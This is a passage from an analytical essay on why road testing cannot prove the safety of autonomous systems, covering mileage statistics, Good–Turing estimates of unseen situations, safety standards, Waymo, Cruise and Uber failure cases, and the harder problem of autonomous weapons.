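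| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if equal to the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

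A fleet of autonomous cars would have to drive 215 billion miles to show that it causes 5% fewer deaths than human drivers. The required distance grows quickly as the two death rates get closer.

The fourth premise is too strong for injuries and crashes. A company can drive a few million miles with trained staff at the wheel before it carries any passengers, and if those miles are typical, they put a useful upper limit on the rate of common kinds of harm. Kalra and Paddock concluded that testing before release could not supply the evidence for deaths.

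Their fleet of 100 cars now looks small. In a 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one participant objected that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is correct, but putting 100,000 cars on public roads is deployment by any ordinary standard. A large fleet can therefore produce the evidence, but only after the developer needed it.

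### What 271 million driverless miles prove

Waymo has since driven almost all of the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's simplest case. In May 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* cited 170 million driverless miles. In June, CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* reported more than 220 million through the end of March. Waymo now reports 271.3 million through June 2026. At about 50 million miles a quarter, it would have passed 275 million in early July.

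If nobody had died in crashes involving Waymo's cars, the rule of three would put their death rate at no more than 1.1 per 100 million miles, the same as the 2013 rate for human drivers. A single death would raise that limit to about 1.7. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers the mileage still too small for a statistically significant result. It groups deaths with serious injuries, and it reports far lower rates than those of human drivers both for that group and for injuries overall.

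The national benchmark is also a poor match for Waymo's routes. It includes motorways, country roads and motorcycles, while Waymo's comparison covers ordinary streets in five metropolitan areas. Waymo advises against using a national average because crash rates differ so much from place to place. The death rate for human driving also fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a fleet's target may change during the years it takes to reach it.

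A more basic difficulty is that the system and its surroundings changed while the miles accumulated. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defends Kalra and Paddock's reasoning as straightforward classical statistics, but points out that it assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Waymo's total combines all its software and hardware releases. If, for illustration, ten releases had each driven 27 million miles without a death, the limit of 1.1 per 100 million would apply to the average of the ten. For the newest release alone, which will carry future passengers, the limit would be 11 per 100 million, ten times the human rate.

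Waymo replies that researchers commonly pool data, for example by combining cars from several manufacturers to evaluate automatic emergency braking, and that splitting the data would leave too little in each part. It also says that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown. Pooling is cautious if every release is at least as safe as the one before, since the average then overstates the newest release's failure rate. But the mileage cannot show that this condition holds, so Waymo relies on a separate review of each release before it goes into use. Confidence in the current software therefore depends partly on the quality of that review.

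Moving to a new city raises the same issue. Atlanta accounts for 8.6 million of the miles. Those miles alone could only show a death rate below about 35 per 100 million miles, roughly 32 times the human rate. Any stronger claim about Atlanta relies on its streets being similar to those of Phoenix or Los Angeles. In July 2026, Waymo announced that it would soon drive without a human specialist in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. Waymo says on its safety page that the cities in its comparison have no appreciable snowfall. Denver gets plenty of snow, so the share of snowy roads in the formula is about to rise from nearly zero, and the 271 million miles driven so far provide almost no information about the probability of failure on those roads.

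Before Waymo opens in Denver, its record elsewhere is the largest source of evidence about how its cars will do there. That record is good evidence for the many situations Denver shares with Phoenix, but it puts no upper limit on how often the cars could fail in the rest. This supports the fourth premise because the fleet keeps moving to places where its past trials are no longer a random sample of how the cars are used, which is a narrower reason than the size of the numbers.

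### Targets that no fleet could test

Aviation engineers faced the problem of how much testing is needed long before carmakers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software that should have at most a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. Software that just meets this limit fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until its first failure would take about 1.1 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. A good estimate of the failure rate would take even longer, because a single failure gives only a very rough one.

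Butler and Finelli call a system ultrareliable if it fails less than once in 10 million hours. At 25 mph, the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles is about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours, a little short of that standard. This explains why a large taxi fleet can come close to testing the human benchmark, while nobody can test the aviation benchmark. It also means that stricter safety targets for cars soon become impractical to test. To show that its cars were ten times safer than human drivers, a company would need 2.75 billion miles without a death, which would take nearly 14 years at Waymo's recent pace.

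A Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior opinion and updates it on the evidence, gives a similar answer. Suppose an engineer starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible. After *t* hours without a failure, the probability that the system will run for another *T* hours without one is *t*/(*t* + *T*). A clean record of 1,000 hours gives only a 50% chance that the next 1,000 will also be free of failures. For a 10-hour flight to have a 1 in a billion chance of failure, *t* must be about 10 billion hours, the same as Butler and Finelli's figure. An engineer who starts with a more favourable opinion needs fewer hours, but the conclusion then depends mostly on the justification for that opinion.

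Other specialists in software reliability agree about the limit. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites Littlewood and Strigini (1993) for the same negative view of software that needs ultra-high dependability. The same paper notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

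One possible way round the limit is to build a very reliable system from moderately reliable parts, whose failure rates testers can measure. Suppose three teams each write a program that fails in one hour out of 10,000, and an aircraft follows the majority. If the programs fail independently, the chance that two fail in the same hour is about 3 in 100 million. But if one failure in a hundred comes from an input that all three teams misunderstood, the aircraft fails about once in a million hours, some 33 times as often. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can confirm independence at this level by experiment, because that would take as much testing as the method was meant to save. Open environments make shared failures more likely, since if one team never thought of an object, the others may well have missed it too.

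### Testing rare situations on purpose

Testers can also use the formula for total failure to shorten testing, by staging floods on a track or in a simulator instead of waiting for them. If floods make up one situation in a million, a car has to meet about 10 billion situations on the road to encounter 10,000 floods. A simulator can run 10,000 floods in an afternoon, which lets testers measure the probability of failure in a flood precisely. They then need only weather and traffic records to work out what share of situations are floods. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation, accelerated testing and staged scenarios for this reason, although they expect some uncertainty to remain.

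Waymo used this method to study fatal crashes without waiting for new ones to happen. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of one driver at a time. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes human drivers have, but a set of human crashes cannot include those that only a machine would have. For example, Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that followed an articulated bus, tracked only its front half, and ran into the back half.

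The result also depends on how closely the simulator matches reality. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for removing debris from orbit, which its designers tested both in simulation and on a physical testbed. The arm seemed to meet some requirements in simulation that the hardware could not meet.

Testers can stage known kinds of situation instead of waiting a long time for them to occur, but they cannot stage kinds that nobody has thought of. They don't know what share of situations each of those kinds makes up, or how likely the system is to fail in them. They can still estimate the combined share of those kinds from the situations they have already seen.

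### The Good–Turing estimate

The unseen share is the probability that the next situation will be of a kind that never came up in testing. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good worked out how to estimate it during their wartime codebreaking, and Good published the method in 1953. Testers count the kinds that occur exactly once in their records and divide that count by the total number of encounters. If a test fleet has recorded 10,000 encounters and 120 kinds occur exactly once, the estimated unseen share is 1.2%.

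This works because each recorded encounter can be treated as if it came after all the others. Of the 10,000 encounters, 120 were the only ones of their kind, so each of those would have been new to a fleet that had seen only the other 9,999. The next encounter should be new about as often, or about 1.2% of the time.

A kind of situation with share *pᵢ* occurs exactly once in *N* independent encounters with probability *Npᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ᴺ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds seen exactly once. Dividing by *N* gives the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ᴺ⁻¹, which is the probability that an encounter is of a kind missing from *N* − 1 others. The calculation doesn't require knowing how many kinds exist.

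A system may handle most new situations well, so the unseen share is not a failure rate. Testers can use the system's results in the 120 kinds it met only once to estimate how often unseen kinds will cause failures. If it failed in 6 of the 120, unseen kinds should cause about 6 failures per 10,000 encounters. Repairing those six faults does not lower this rate unless the repairs also help with kinds the system has yet to meet.

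For more certainty, testers can fix their list of known kinds and then start a new run. If the next *m* encounters are all of kinds on the list, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/*m* on the unseen share. Showing that this share is below 1 in a million takes 3 million encounters with no new kinds.

These estimates assume that the encounters are independent and come from the operational profile that the system will face in service. That assumption fails when the system moves to another city, and also as time passes. Testers could not have predicted from the records of a fleet that drove in 2015 how common electric scooters would become. An enemy deliberately breaks the assumption by looking for situations that a weapon handles badly.

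Clustering can make the estimate too low. If a fleet meets forty horses in a single parade and no others, "horse" counts as a kind seen forty times, even though the fleet encountered horses only once. Counting each kind at most once per trip removes most of this error.

The estimate of the unseen share also depends on how testers define a kind of situation. If they record every person on foot as "pedestrian", almost no kind occurs only once and the estimate is tiny. Recording clothing, posture and whatever the person is carrying makes nearly every encounter unique, and the estimate approaches 100%. To choose a useful level of detail, testers must already know which differences matter, which is what they were hoping to learn.

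Someone also has to notice when an encounter is new. If the car's software mistakes a horse for a cyclist and compiles the records itself, it will record the encounter as a familiar one. People therefore have to review at least a sample of the raw recordings. Otherwise, the estimate of how often new situations occur will be lowest for the software that is worst at recognising them.

### Why fixing failures one by one is slow

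When a system fails, developers usually find and fix the cause and then continue testing, so the system should improve with every mile. How fast it improves depends on how the hazards are distributed. Koopman argued in a 2018 talk, *The heavy tail safety ceiling*, that a heavy-tailed distribution limits how safe this process can make a car.

Three imaginary cities show the effect. Once every 1,000 miles, a new car in each city meets a hazard it cannot handle, and its developers permanently fix each kind of hazard the first time it occurs. The first city has 10 kinds of hazard, each met once in 10,000 miles. The second has 10,000 kinds, each met once in 10 million miles. The third has 2 kinds met once in 10,000 miles, 20 met once in 100,000, 200 once in a million, 2,000 once in 10 million and 20,000 once in 100 million. The table gives the average share of the original hazard rate that remains.

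| Test miles driven | 10 common kinds | 10,000 equally rare kinds | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 37% | 99.9% | 85% |
| 100,000 | under 0.01% | 99% | 65% |
| 1 million | practically 0 | 90% | 45% |
| 10 million | practically 0 | 37% | 25% |
| 100 million | practically 0 | under 0.01% | 7% |

The mixture is perhaps the most realistic case and also the most misleading. The car's hazard rate falls by more than half in the first million miles, which looks like rapid progress, but each further tenfold increase in distance removes only about another fifth of the original rate.

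Testers can use the Good–Turing estimate to tell which type of city they are in. After a million miles in the city with 10,000 rare kinds, a fleet would have recorded about 1,000 hazards, and about 905 of them would be of kinds it had met only once. The estimated unseen share is 905 out of 1,000, or about 90%, which matches the table. The developers would then know that their testing had covered only a small share of the hazards.

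Butler and Finelli found the same slowdown in real software. They used data from an experiment in which Nagel and Skrivan repaired a program each time it failed and measured how often it failed afterwards. Between the first and third repairs, its failure probability fell from 98% per input to 0.26%. Three more repairs lowered it only to 0.08%. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to these figures and extended it to the aviation target of 1 failure in a billion 10-hour flights. They estimated that developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

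Real repairs sometimes fail or introduce new faults, which makes a developer's task harder than it is in the imaginary cities. But the cities may also overstate the difficulty, because they assume that every kind of hazard needs its own repair. A car that learns to stop for any solid object in its lane has dealt with many rare kinds of hazard at once. If most rare hazards share a few causes, the tail is much lighter for the developer than a list of objects would suggest. Koopman and Widen allow that technical methods could make a system acceptably safe despite a heavy tail, but they insist that developers cannot ignore the risk that remains after release.

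### How safety standards treat unknown hazards

The road vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug, while ISO 21448 covers weaknesses in the design itself. ISO 21448 calls the circumstances that expose such a weakness a triggering condition. Low sun on a wet road would be one if it caused the car to fail to detect a pedestrian.

Under ISO 21448, developers look for triggering conditions through analysis and tests. Finding one makes an unknown hazard known, so they can reduce it. They repeat the process until the risk from known and unknown hazards is no longer unreasonable. The standards define unreasonable risk by what society accepts as moral. Koopman and Widen object that a heavy tail may prevent developers from reducing the risk that far before release. Their criticism is strongest where the hazards resemble those of the second and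 third imaginary cities.

They also point out that carmakers usually judge hazards one at a time, and that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require adding them up. The formula at the start of the section shows why this matters. A hazard that kills one person per 10 billion miles looks negligible next to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, but ten thousand such hazards together kill one person per million miles, about 92 times the human rate.

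UL 4600, a standard specific to autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding up the risks. It requires the developer to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. The developer must also track safety performance indicators, measurements that test the argument against experience. For example, the developer might assume in the safety case that the car drives into standing water less than once in 50 million miles. If the fleet does so more often, the assumption is false, and the developer has to revise both the car and the argument.

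Supporters of ISO 21448 can answer that the standard requires the remaining risk to be reasonable, not that every hazard be listed. It also allows for gaps in specifications and provides for improvement when new hazards emerge. This answer works as long as the developer can estimate the remaining risk well enough to judge whether it is reasonable. A few million miles of typical driving may be enough to estimate the risk of injury in a city where conditions are stable. Estimates of the risk of death, or of the risk in a city with unfamiliar weather, depend largely on engineering judgement.

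UL 4600 states more openly that developers should expect the risk to be acceptable at release, but that this expectation may be quite uncertain, and it requires them to test it with evidence from the road. Koopman and Widen still consider the standard's definition of a safety case too narrow, because the definition covers only a given environment. The standard partly compensates with long lists of unusual conditions for developers to consider.

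When a company gathers evidence after release, passengers and bystanders carry some of the risk. In April 2026, after one of its taxis entered a flooded, impassable road in San Antonio, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because their software could let them slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. According to the Los Angeles Times, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and installed an interim update while it developed a full remedy. UL 4600 is meant to produce this kind of correction, which in this case came after the hazard had appeared on a public road.

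Indicators also have to measure the right things. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, for example by stopping where emergency vehicles needed to pass. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents injured anyone, so a company that tracked only crashes and injuries could have met all its targets without learning of the problem.

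## How gaps in the model cause failures: the record of driverless cars

Driverless cars provide the best public record of machines meeting situations their developers did not plan for. Cummings (2026) notes in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* that armed forces are reluctant to share their systems' failures. But companies that run driverless cars in the United States must report crashes and recalls for safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. For a driverless taxi, a recall usually means new software or tighter limits on where it may drive, and may not require a visit to a garage.

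These reports often state what a car had detected before it failed. In most of the well-documented cases, the sensors had picked up the person, bus or water, but the software then misjudged what it was, where it would go or how to respond.

### Labelling and predicting

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked her bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 45 mph, or 20 metres per second, it was about 112 metres away. By the braking formula from the crossroads example, *v*²/2*d*, the car could have stopped in that distance by braking gently, at 1.8 m/s².

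Uber's software labelled the woman crossing the road as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, when stopping would have required a deceleration of about 8 m/s², close to the limit for dry asphalt. The car still did not brake immediately, because Uber had programmed a one-second delay to avoid emergency stops for false alarms.

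Uber relied on a person behind the wheel to make up for such gaps, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

A related failure occurred in San Francisco in March 2023, when a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran into the back of an articulated bus. According to Koopman and Widen, the car's sensors had detected the rear half of the bus, but its tracking software ignored it. The software apparently had no adequate description of a vehicle that bends in the middle. A simpler system that braked for any large surface ahead would have avoided the crash without a category for buses, so a more detailed list of object types does not always make a car safer.

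### Losing track of people who are out of sight

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but struck her, and she fell underneath it. It then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. According to Cummings, she spent almost a year in hospital.

The taxi's camera had detected the woman, and its accelerometers registered the impact a moment later, but the taxi had no sensors that could detect a person underneath it. Cruise told NHTSA in its recall notice that the software had classed the impact as a side collision, and the taxi was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side collision. That rule makes sense when another car has clipped the taxi. The software had data showing that a pedestrian had been directly in front of the car and that the car had just hit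 something, but it failed to connect the two.

Cummings differs from Koopman and Widen on whether the taxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Cummings writes that the taxi predicted a collision at least seven seconds ahead and sped up instead of slowing down. Koopman and Widen say only that it could arguably have driven more defensively. They are firmer that it could have avoided dragging her. A rule against moving until someone has located the injured pedestrian would have prevented the dragging. Cruise tried to present the accident as a freak event that nobody could have foreseen. The events that led up to the impact were indeed unusual, but a developer can write that rule without foreseeing how the pedestrian came to be there.

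A crash on 8 May 2026 had a similar cause. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises Waymo's filing, police officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and a Waymo taxi stopped when one signalled it to. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the taxi moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies is a secondary source, but a shorter Reuters account in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, agrees that the taxi followed the officer's directions before something blocked its view. In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 vehicles in its driverless fleet over this fault. It had finished installing the new software on 6 November, six months after the crash and nearly two weeks before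 it filed the recall.

In both accidents, the software treated something it could no longer observe as if it had gone. Making the software remember everything indefinitely would cause other failures. A police officer's signal to stop still applies while a passing lorry hides the officer, but it ends when the officer waves the traffic on or leaves, and a taxi may not observe either event. If the taxi kept obeying the signal, it would block the intersection. The software therefore needs to model how long different facts stay true, which for a police officer's order depends on what the officer intends.

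### Detecting a hazard and driving on

The clearest case of a car recognising a danger and driving into it happened during a flood in San Antonio on 20 April 2026. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty taxi on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might be unable to cross, slowed down, and kept going.

Lidar cannot measure the depth of water, as Cummings points out, so the taxi's software had to choose between slowing down and stopping without knowing whether the water was a puddle or a deep flood. Slowing down is the right response to a puddle, because a car that stopped for every puddle on a fast road would risk rear-end collisions. But suppose that entering a deep flood is 100 times as bad as stopping needlessly. Stopping is then the better choice whenever the chance that the water is deep exceeds about 1%, so the car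 should stop even when the road is probably passable. The taxi's software either underestimated that chance or gave too little weight to the harm of entering a flood.

Waymo's tighter weather restrictions and map changes kept its taxis off fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. Neither measure changes what a taxi does when it meets water, and NHTSA required an amended report describing a full remedy. The restrictions evidently did not solve the problem. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because its taxis were entering flooded streets.

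Waymo's driverless taxis also failed to act correctly around school buses that they had recognised. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and wait until the lights go off. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes taxis that stopped for a bus, or began to, and then set off while the lights were still flashing. Waymo had installed new software by 17 November 2025, but on 12 January 2026 one of its taxis in Austin passed a bus that was picking up students, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the update had failed. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

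Most of these failures involved familiar kinds of thing in circumstances that the developers had not worked through, such as a police officer hidden by a lorry. A stopped school bus is large and brightly coloured, it follows a known routine, and every learner driver studies the rule about it. Floods and police officers are largely familiar too. The omitted situations from which the four-premise argument starts therefore include familiar things in unexamined circumstances, as well as strange objects such as the loose horse. Adding objects to the model's list would have done little to prevent most of these failures.

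### Closed freeway lanes

Such a gap can be hard to repair, as Waymo's difficulties with closed freeway lanes show. One Waymo taxi on 11 April 2026, and five more on 19 April, drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix and entered construction zones. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had made operational changes to help the cars better detect and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and into lanes where construction was under way.

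In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the first case, the software's model did not describe closed lanes well enough. In the second, the software may have recognised the closure but treated another hazard, perhaps a slow vehicle ahead, as the greater danger. Better maps could have prevented the entries in Phoenix, since those construction zones were planned in advance, but they would not correct a wrong ranking of hazards.

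Waymo recalled 3,871 taxis and updated their software between 16 and 29 June. The new version was meant to recognise freeway construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be in one. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned construction zones more reliably and let remote staff help more when a taxi entered one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

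The incidents resumed in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from Waymo's filing that its taxis had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision or injury. In the two that drew the most attention, three taxis entered an active construction zone on 5 November, and the next day a taxi briefly used the shoulder to try to get past Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic (The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets, and on 19 November it filed a recall over closed freeway lanes before it had finished a remedy.

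### Whether the June remedy was incomplete

The June remedy was incomplete in practice. Waymo meant it to keep taxis out of freeway construction zones, and every affected taxi had it by the end of June, but three taxis drove into such a zone in November. The Department of Motor Vehicles told CBS News that the November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* also concluded that the summer's fixes had not fully addressed the problem.

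It is harder to say whether the same fault survived. Waymo describes the November defect more broadly, as a car entering and continuing to drive in a closed freeway lane under unusual circumstances. The attempt to pass the Highway Patrol did not involve cones, so a repair for construction zones could work perfectly and still not prevent it. The November recall also includes cars with Waymo's sixth-generation system, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth.

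The remedy may still have reduced the rate of such incidents. Waymo's June report lists 13 entries over 38 days in the spring, and the November filing lists 11 incidents over 40 days in the autumn. These counts are similar, but the number of vehicles under recall grew by 16% in between, and Waymo expanded its service area in California in August. The spring count also includes a period when Waymo had restricted freeway driving. Nobody outside Waymo can work out whether the rate fell, or by how much, without the number of freeway miles in each period.

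The counts are also higher than the number of separate situations the cars got wrong. The 13 spring entries come from only three days, because several taxis running the same software made the same kind of mistake on the same day. Like the parade of forty horses described earlier, each day's entries should be counted once. With three independent occasions in the spring and an unknown number in the autumn, any estimate of a trend would be very rough.

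Waymo changed its procedures in April and its software in June, and after each change its taxis entered closed lanes elsewhere. This resembles the third imaginary city, where each repair removes the kind of hazard that prompted it and leaves many rarer ones. It could also mean that Waymo repaired the wrong thing, for example by improving how its cars recognise cones when the weakness was in how they rank hazards. Publishing the causes of the November incidents would help to show which explanation is right. The answer matters because a developer needs a different remedy for many separate causes than for a single common cause it has missed.

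### How often each kind of failure occurs

Recalls draw attention to some failures but do not show how common they are. Cummings used the reports that companies must file with NHTSA to sort self-driving car crashes from 2023, most of them in San Francisco, into four categories.

| Category | Share of crashes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection | 50% | The car brakes hard for an obstacle that is not there, and the vehicle behind hits it |
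| Unexpected action by others | 33% | Someone does what the car did not predict; Cummings's example is the Cruise dragging |
| Missed detection | 10% | The car hits something it failed to detect, such as a pole or a gate |
| Planning mistake | 7% | The car perceives the scene correctly but chooses a bad path, for example around a cyclist |

The false detections in the largest category are only possible ones, because Cummings infers them from rear-end collisions, which make up half of the self-driving cars' crashes but only about 30% of human drivers'. A car that brakes hard for a real pedestrian can also be hit from behind by an inattentive driver, and the collision looks the same in a crash report. Telling the two apart would require recordings from the car's sensors.

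A crash type's share of all crashes also doesn't measure how often it happens. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance and are struck from behind in 30 of them, while driverless cars have 20 crashes over the same distance and are struck from behind in 10. The share is 50% for driverless cars and 30% for human drivers, even though the driverless cars are struck from behind only a third as often. The 50% share could therefore reflect a serious problem with false detections, a low rate of other crashes, or both.

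Cummings writes that developers had anticipated only missed detections and planning mistakes, and that the categories covering 83% of the crashes emerged once the cars were on real roads. If so, testing before deployment would have missed most of what later went wrong, which would be strong evidence for the fourth premise. But she also writes that researchers have long known these systems can detect obstacles that are not there, and Uber's one-second delay in 2018 existed because of that problem. The companies had probably foreseen false detections but underestimated how often they would lead to crashes, which supports a weaker version of her claim.

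Her categories are harder to apply than they look. She counts Waymo cars driving into flooded roads as missed detections. But in the San Antonio flood, which happened after she wrote, the car detected the water and drove on, which would make it a planning mistake. The data are also from 2023, when Cruise still ran taxis, and both the mix of companies and their software have since changed.

The table shows how remedies for different failures can conflict. A developer can make a car brake less readily to reduce needless stops, as Uber did, but the car will then react later when the danger is real. Making it brake more readily has the opposite effects. Only better recognition of what is on the road reduces both needless stops and late reactions.

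### Waymo's crash rates against those of human drivers

The evidence in Waymo's favour is considerable. In 2025 the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published a study by Waymo's own researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, that covered 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared the cars' crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas, excluding freeways and adjusting the human figures for unreported injuries. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections.

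Later company figures are similar. The Los Angeles Times reports Waymo's claim, based on 170 million miles, that its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, again a reduction of about 92%. Rivers reports that in September 2026 the company claimed a 95% reduction in serious crashes. The Los Angeles Times also analyzed federal data itself for *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. If the rate in that city was also falling, the cars must have driven more than three times as far as the year before.

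Waymo produces most of the comparisons itself, which could distort them. Federal reporting rules limit this risk because outsiders can also count the crashes, but they depend on Waymo for the number of miles driven.

Choosing a fair human benchmark is harder. Average human driving includes people who are drunk, exhausted or speeding, and a careful driver might object that Waymo should have to be safer than careful drivers. The adjustment for unreported injuries could also be too large. But the differences would still be large even if these errors were substantial. If the proper human rate were a third lower than the one Waymo's researchers used, a 92% reduction would shrink to 88%.

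Every company uses remote staff who interpret confusing scenes for the cars or direct their movements. Cummings therefore objects that no true self-driving car exists and that any claim that AI drives better than people is false. Remote help does make the crash record weaker evidence of what the software could do alone, but it matters less to passengers and pedestrians, whose risk depends on how well the car and its remote staff perform together.

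The comparisons cover ordinary streets, so they provide no evidence about driving on freeways, where the closed-lane failures occurred. They also count only crashes, and Waymo reported no collisions in the closed-lane incidents of the autumn. A fleet could drive into construction zones every week without affecting its crash statistics, as long as no car hit anything. For the same reason, the comparisons omit interference with fire engines and the taxis that stopped working during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025. The mileage is still too small for a firm comparison of deaths alone.

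### A good average and unusual failures

A driverless car can have a far better record than human drivers and still fail where almost any of them would succeed. In the failure formula, the total covers every kind of situation, so it can be low even if the car does very badly in one of them. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes over some distance and a driverless fleet has 5, a reduction that would match Waymo's figure of 95%. All 5 could be crashes that a sober human driver would have avoided. The fleet would then have prevented all 100 of the human crashes and caused 5 new ones.

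Koopman and Widen acknowledge that human drivers make every type of mistake on their list. People drive into floods and around barriers, and some have dragged pedestrians. But people usually make these mistakes for different reasons than driverless cars do. A person who drives into deep water has typically misjudged the depth or decided to risk it. If a police officer tells a sober driver to stop, the driver doesn't set off again because a lorry has passed between them.

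If Waymo's figures are right, taking its cars off the streets because their failures are strange would lead to more injuries, mostly to pedestrians, cyclists and motorists hit by human drivers in ordinary crashes. This is a strong reason to judge the cars by their effect on the total risk to road users rather than by their most bizarre mistakes.

But unusual failures matter in ways that an average doesn't capture. Other people plan their work around the mistakes that human drivers make. A road crew sets out a row of cones assuming that drivers will understand it, and an officer directing traffic assumes that a stopped driver will stay stopped. Neither can know when a driverless car will misread the cones or start moving.

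Shared software makes this worse. If it misreads the layout of a construction site or an emergency scene, car after car may make the same mistake until someone at the company intervenes. When a human driver misreads a lane closure, hundreds of others usually read it correctly, but seven Waymo taxis entered closed lanes on a single day.

An average also applies only to the mix of situations in which it was measured. A type of failure that looks negligible in today's record can become important when the service expands to places where floods, road closures or officers directing traffic are more common.

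California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from freeways, where they kept entering construction zones, but let them keep carrying passengers on ordinary streets, where their crash record is good.

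## Autonomous weapons where the enemy changes the environment

California could bar Waymo from freeways and leave its taxis on city streets because public reports showed where the cars were failing. Armed forces publish far less about their systems' failures, and a battlefield is harder than a road to describe in advance.

Waymo's staff survey every street of a new city before its cars drive there alone. An army can usually survey enemy-held ground only from above, and shelling may have changed it by the time a weapon arrives. Training data are also harder for armed forces to get. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (December 2021) explains that researchers on driverless cars can collect more data when they need it. Armed forces may have plenty of overhead images from satellites and drones but very few of any other kind. Secrecy can also keep developers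 from using existing images.

Simulators fill only part of this gap. *A New Take on Modeling & Simulation for Improved Autonomy*, from the American defence information centre DSIAC, gives the example of a drone that moves from a dense city to a coast, where its sensors deliver very different data. Military systems also face far more unknown variables than driverless cars that stay inside a mapped area.

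On a battlefield, smoke, dust and damage degrade an autonomous weapon's sensors, and jamming can cut its radio link. A driverless taxi that can't interpret its surroundings can stop and contact remote staff for help, but a drone under jamming often can't reach an operator.

Unlike a self-driving car, which has to avoid hitting anyone, an autonomous weapon has to distinguish fighters from civilians. That distinction may depend on what people are doing or intend to do, which a camera may not show. In Ukraine, soldiers often use civilian vehicles, so a weapon may have to attack one van and spare an identical one.

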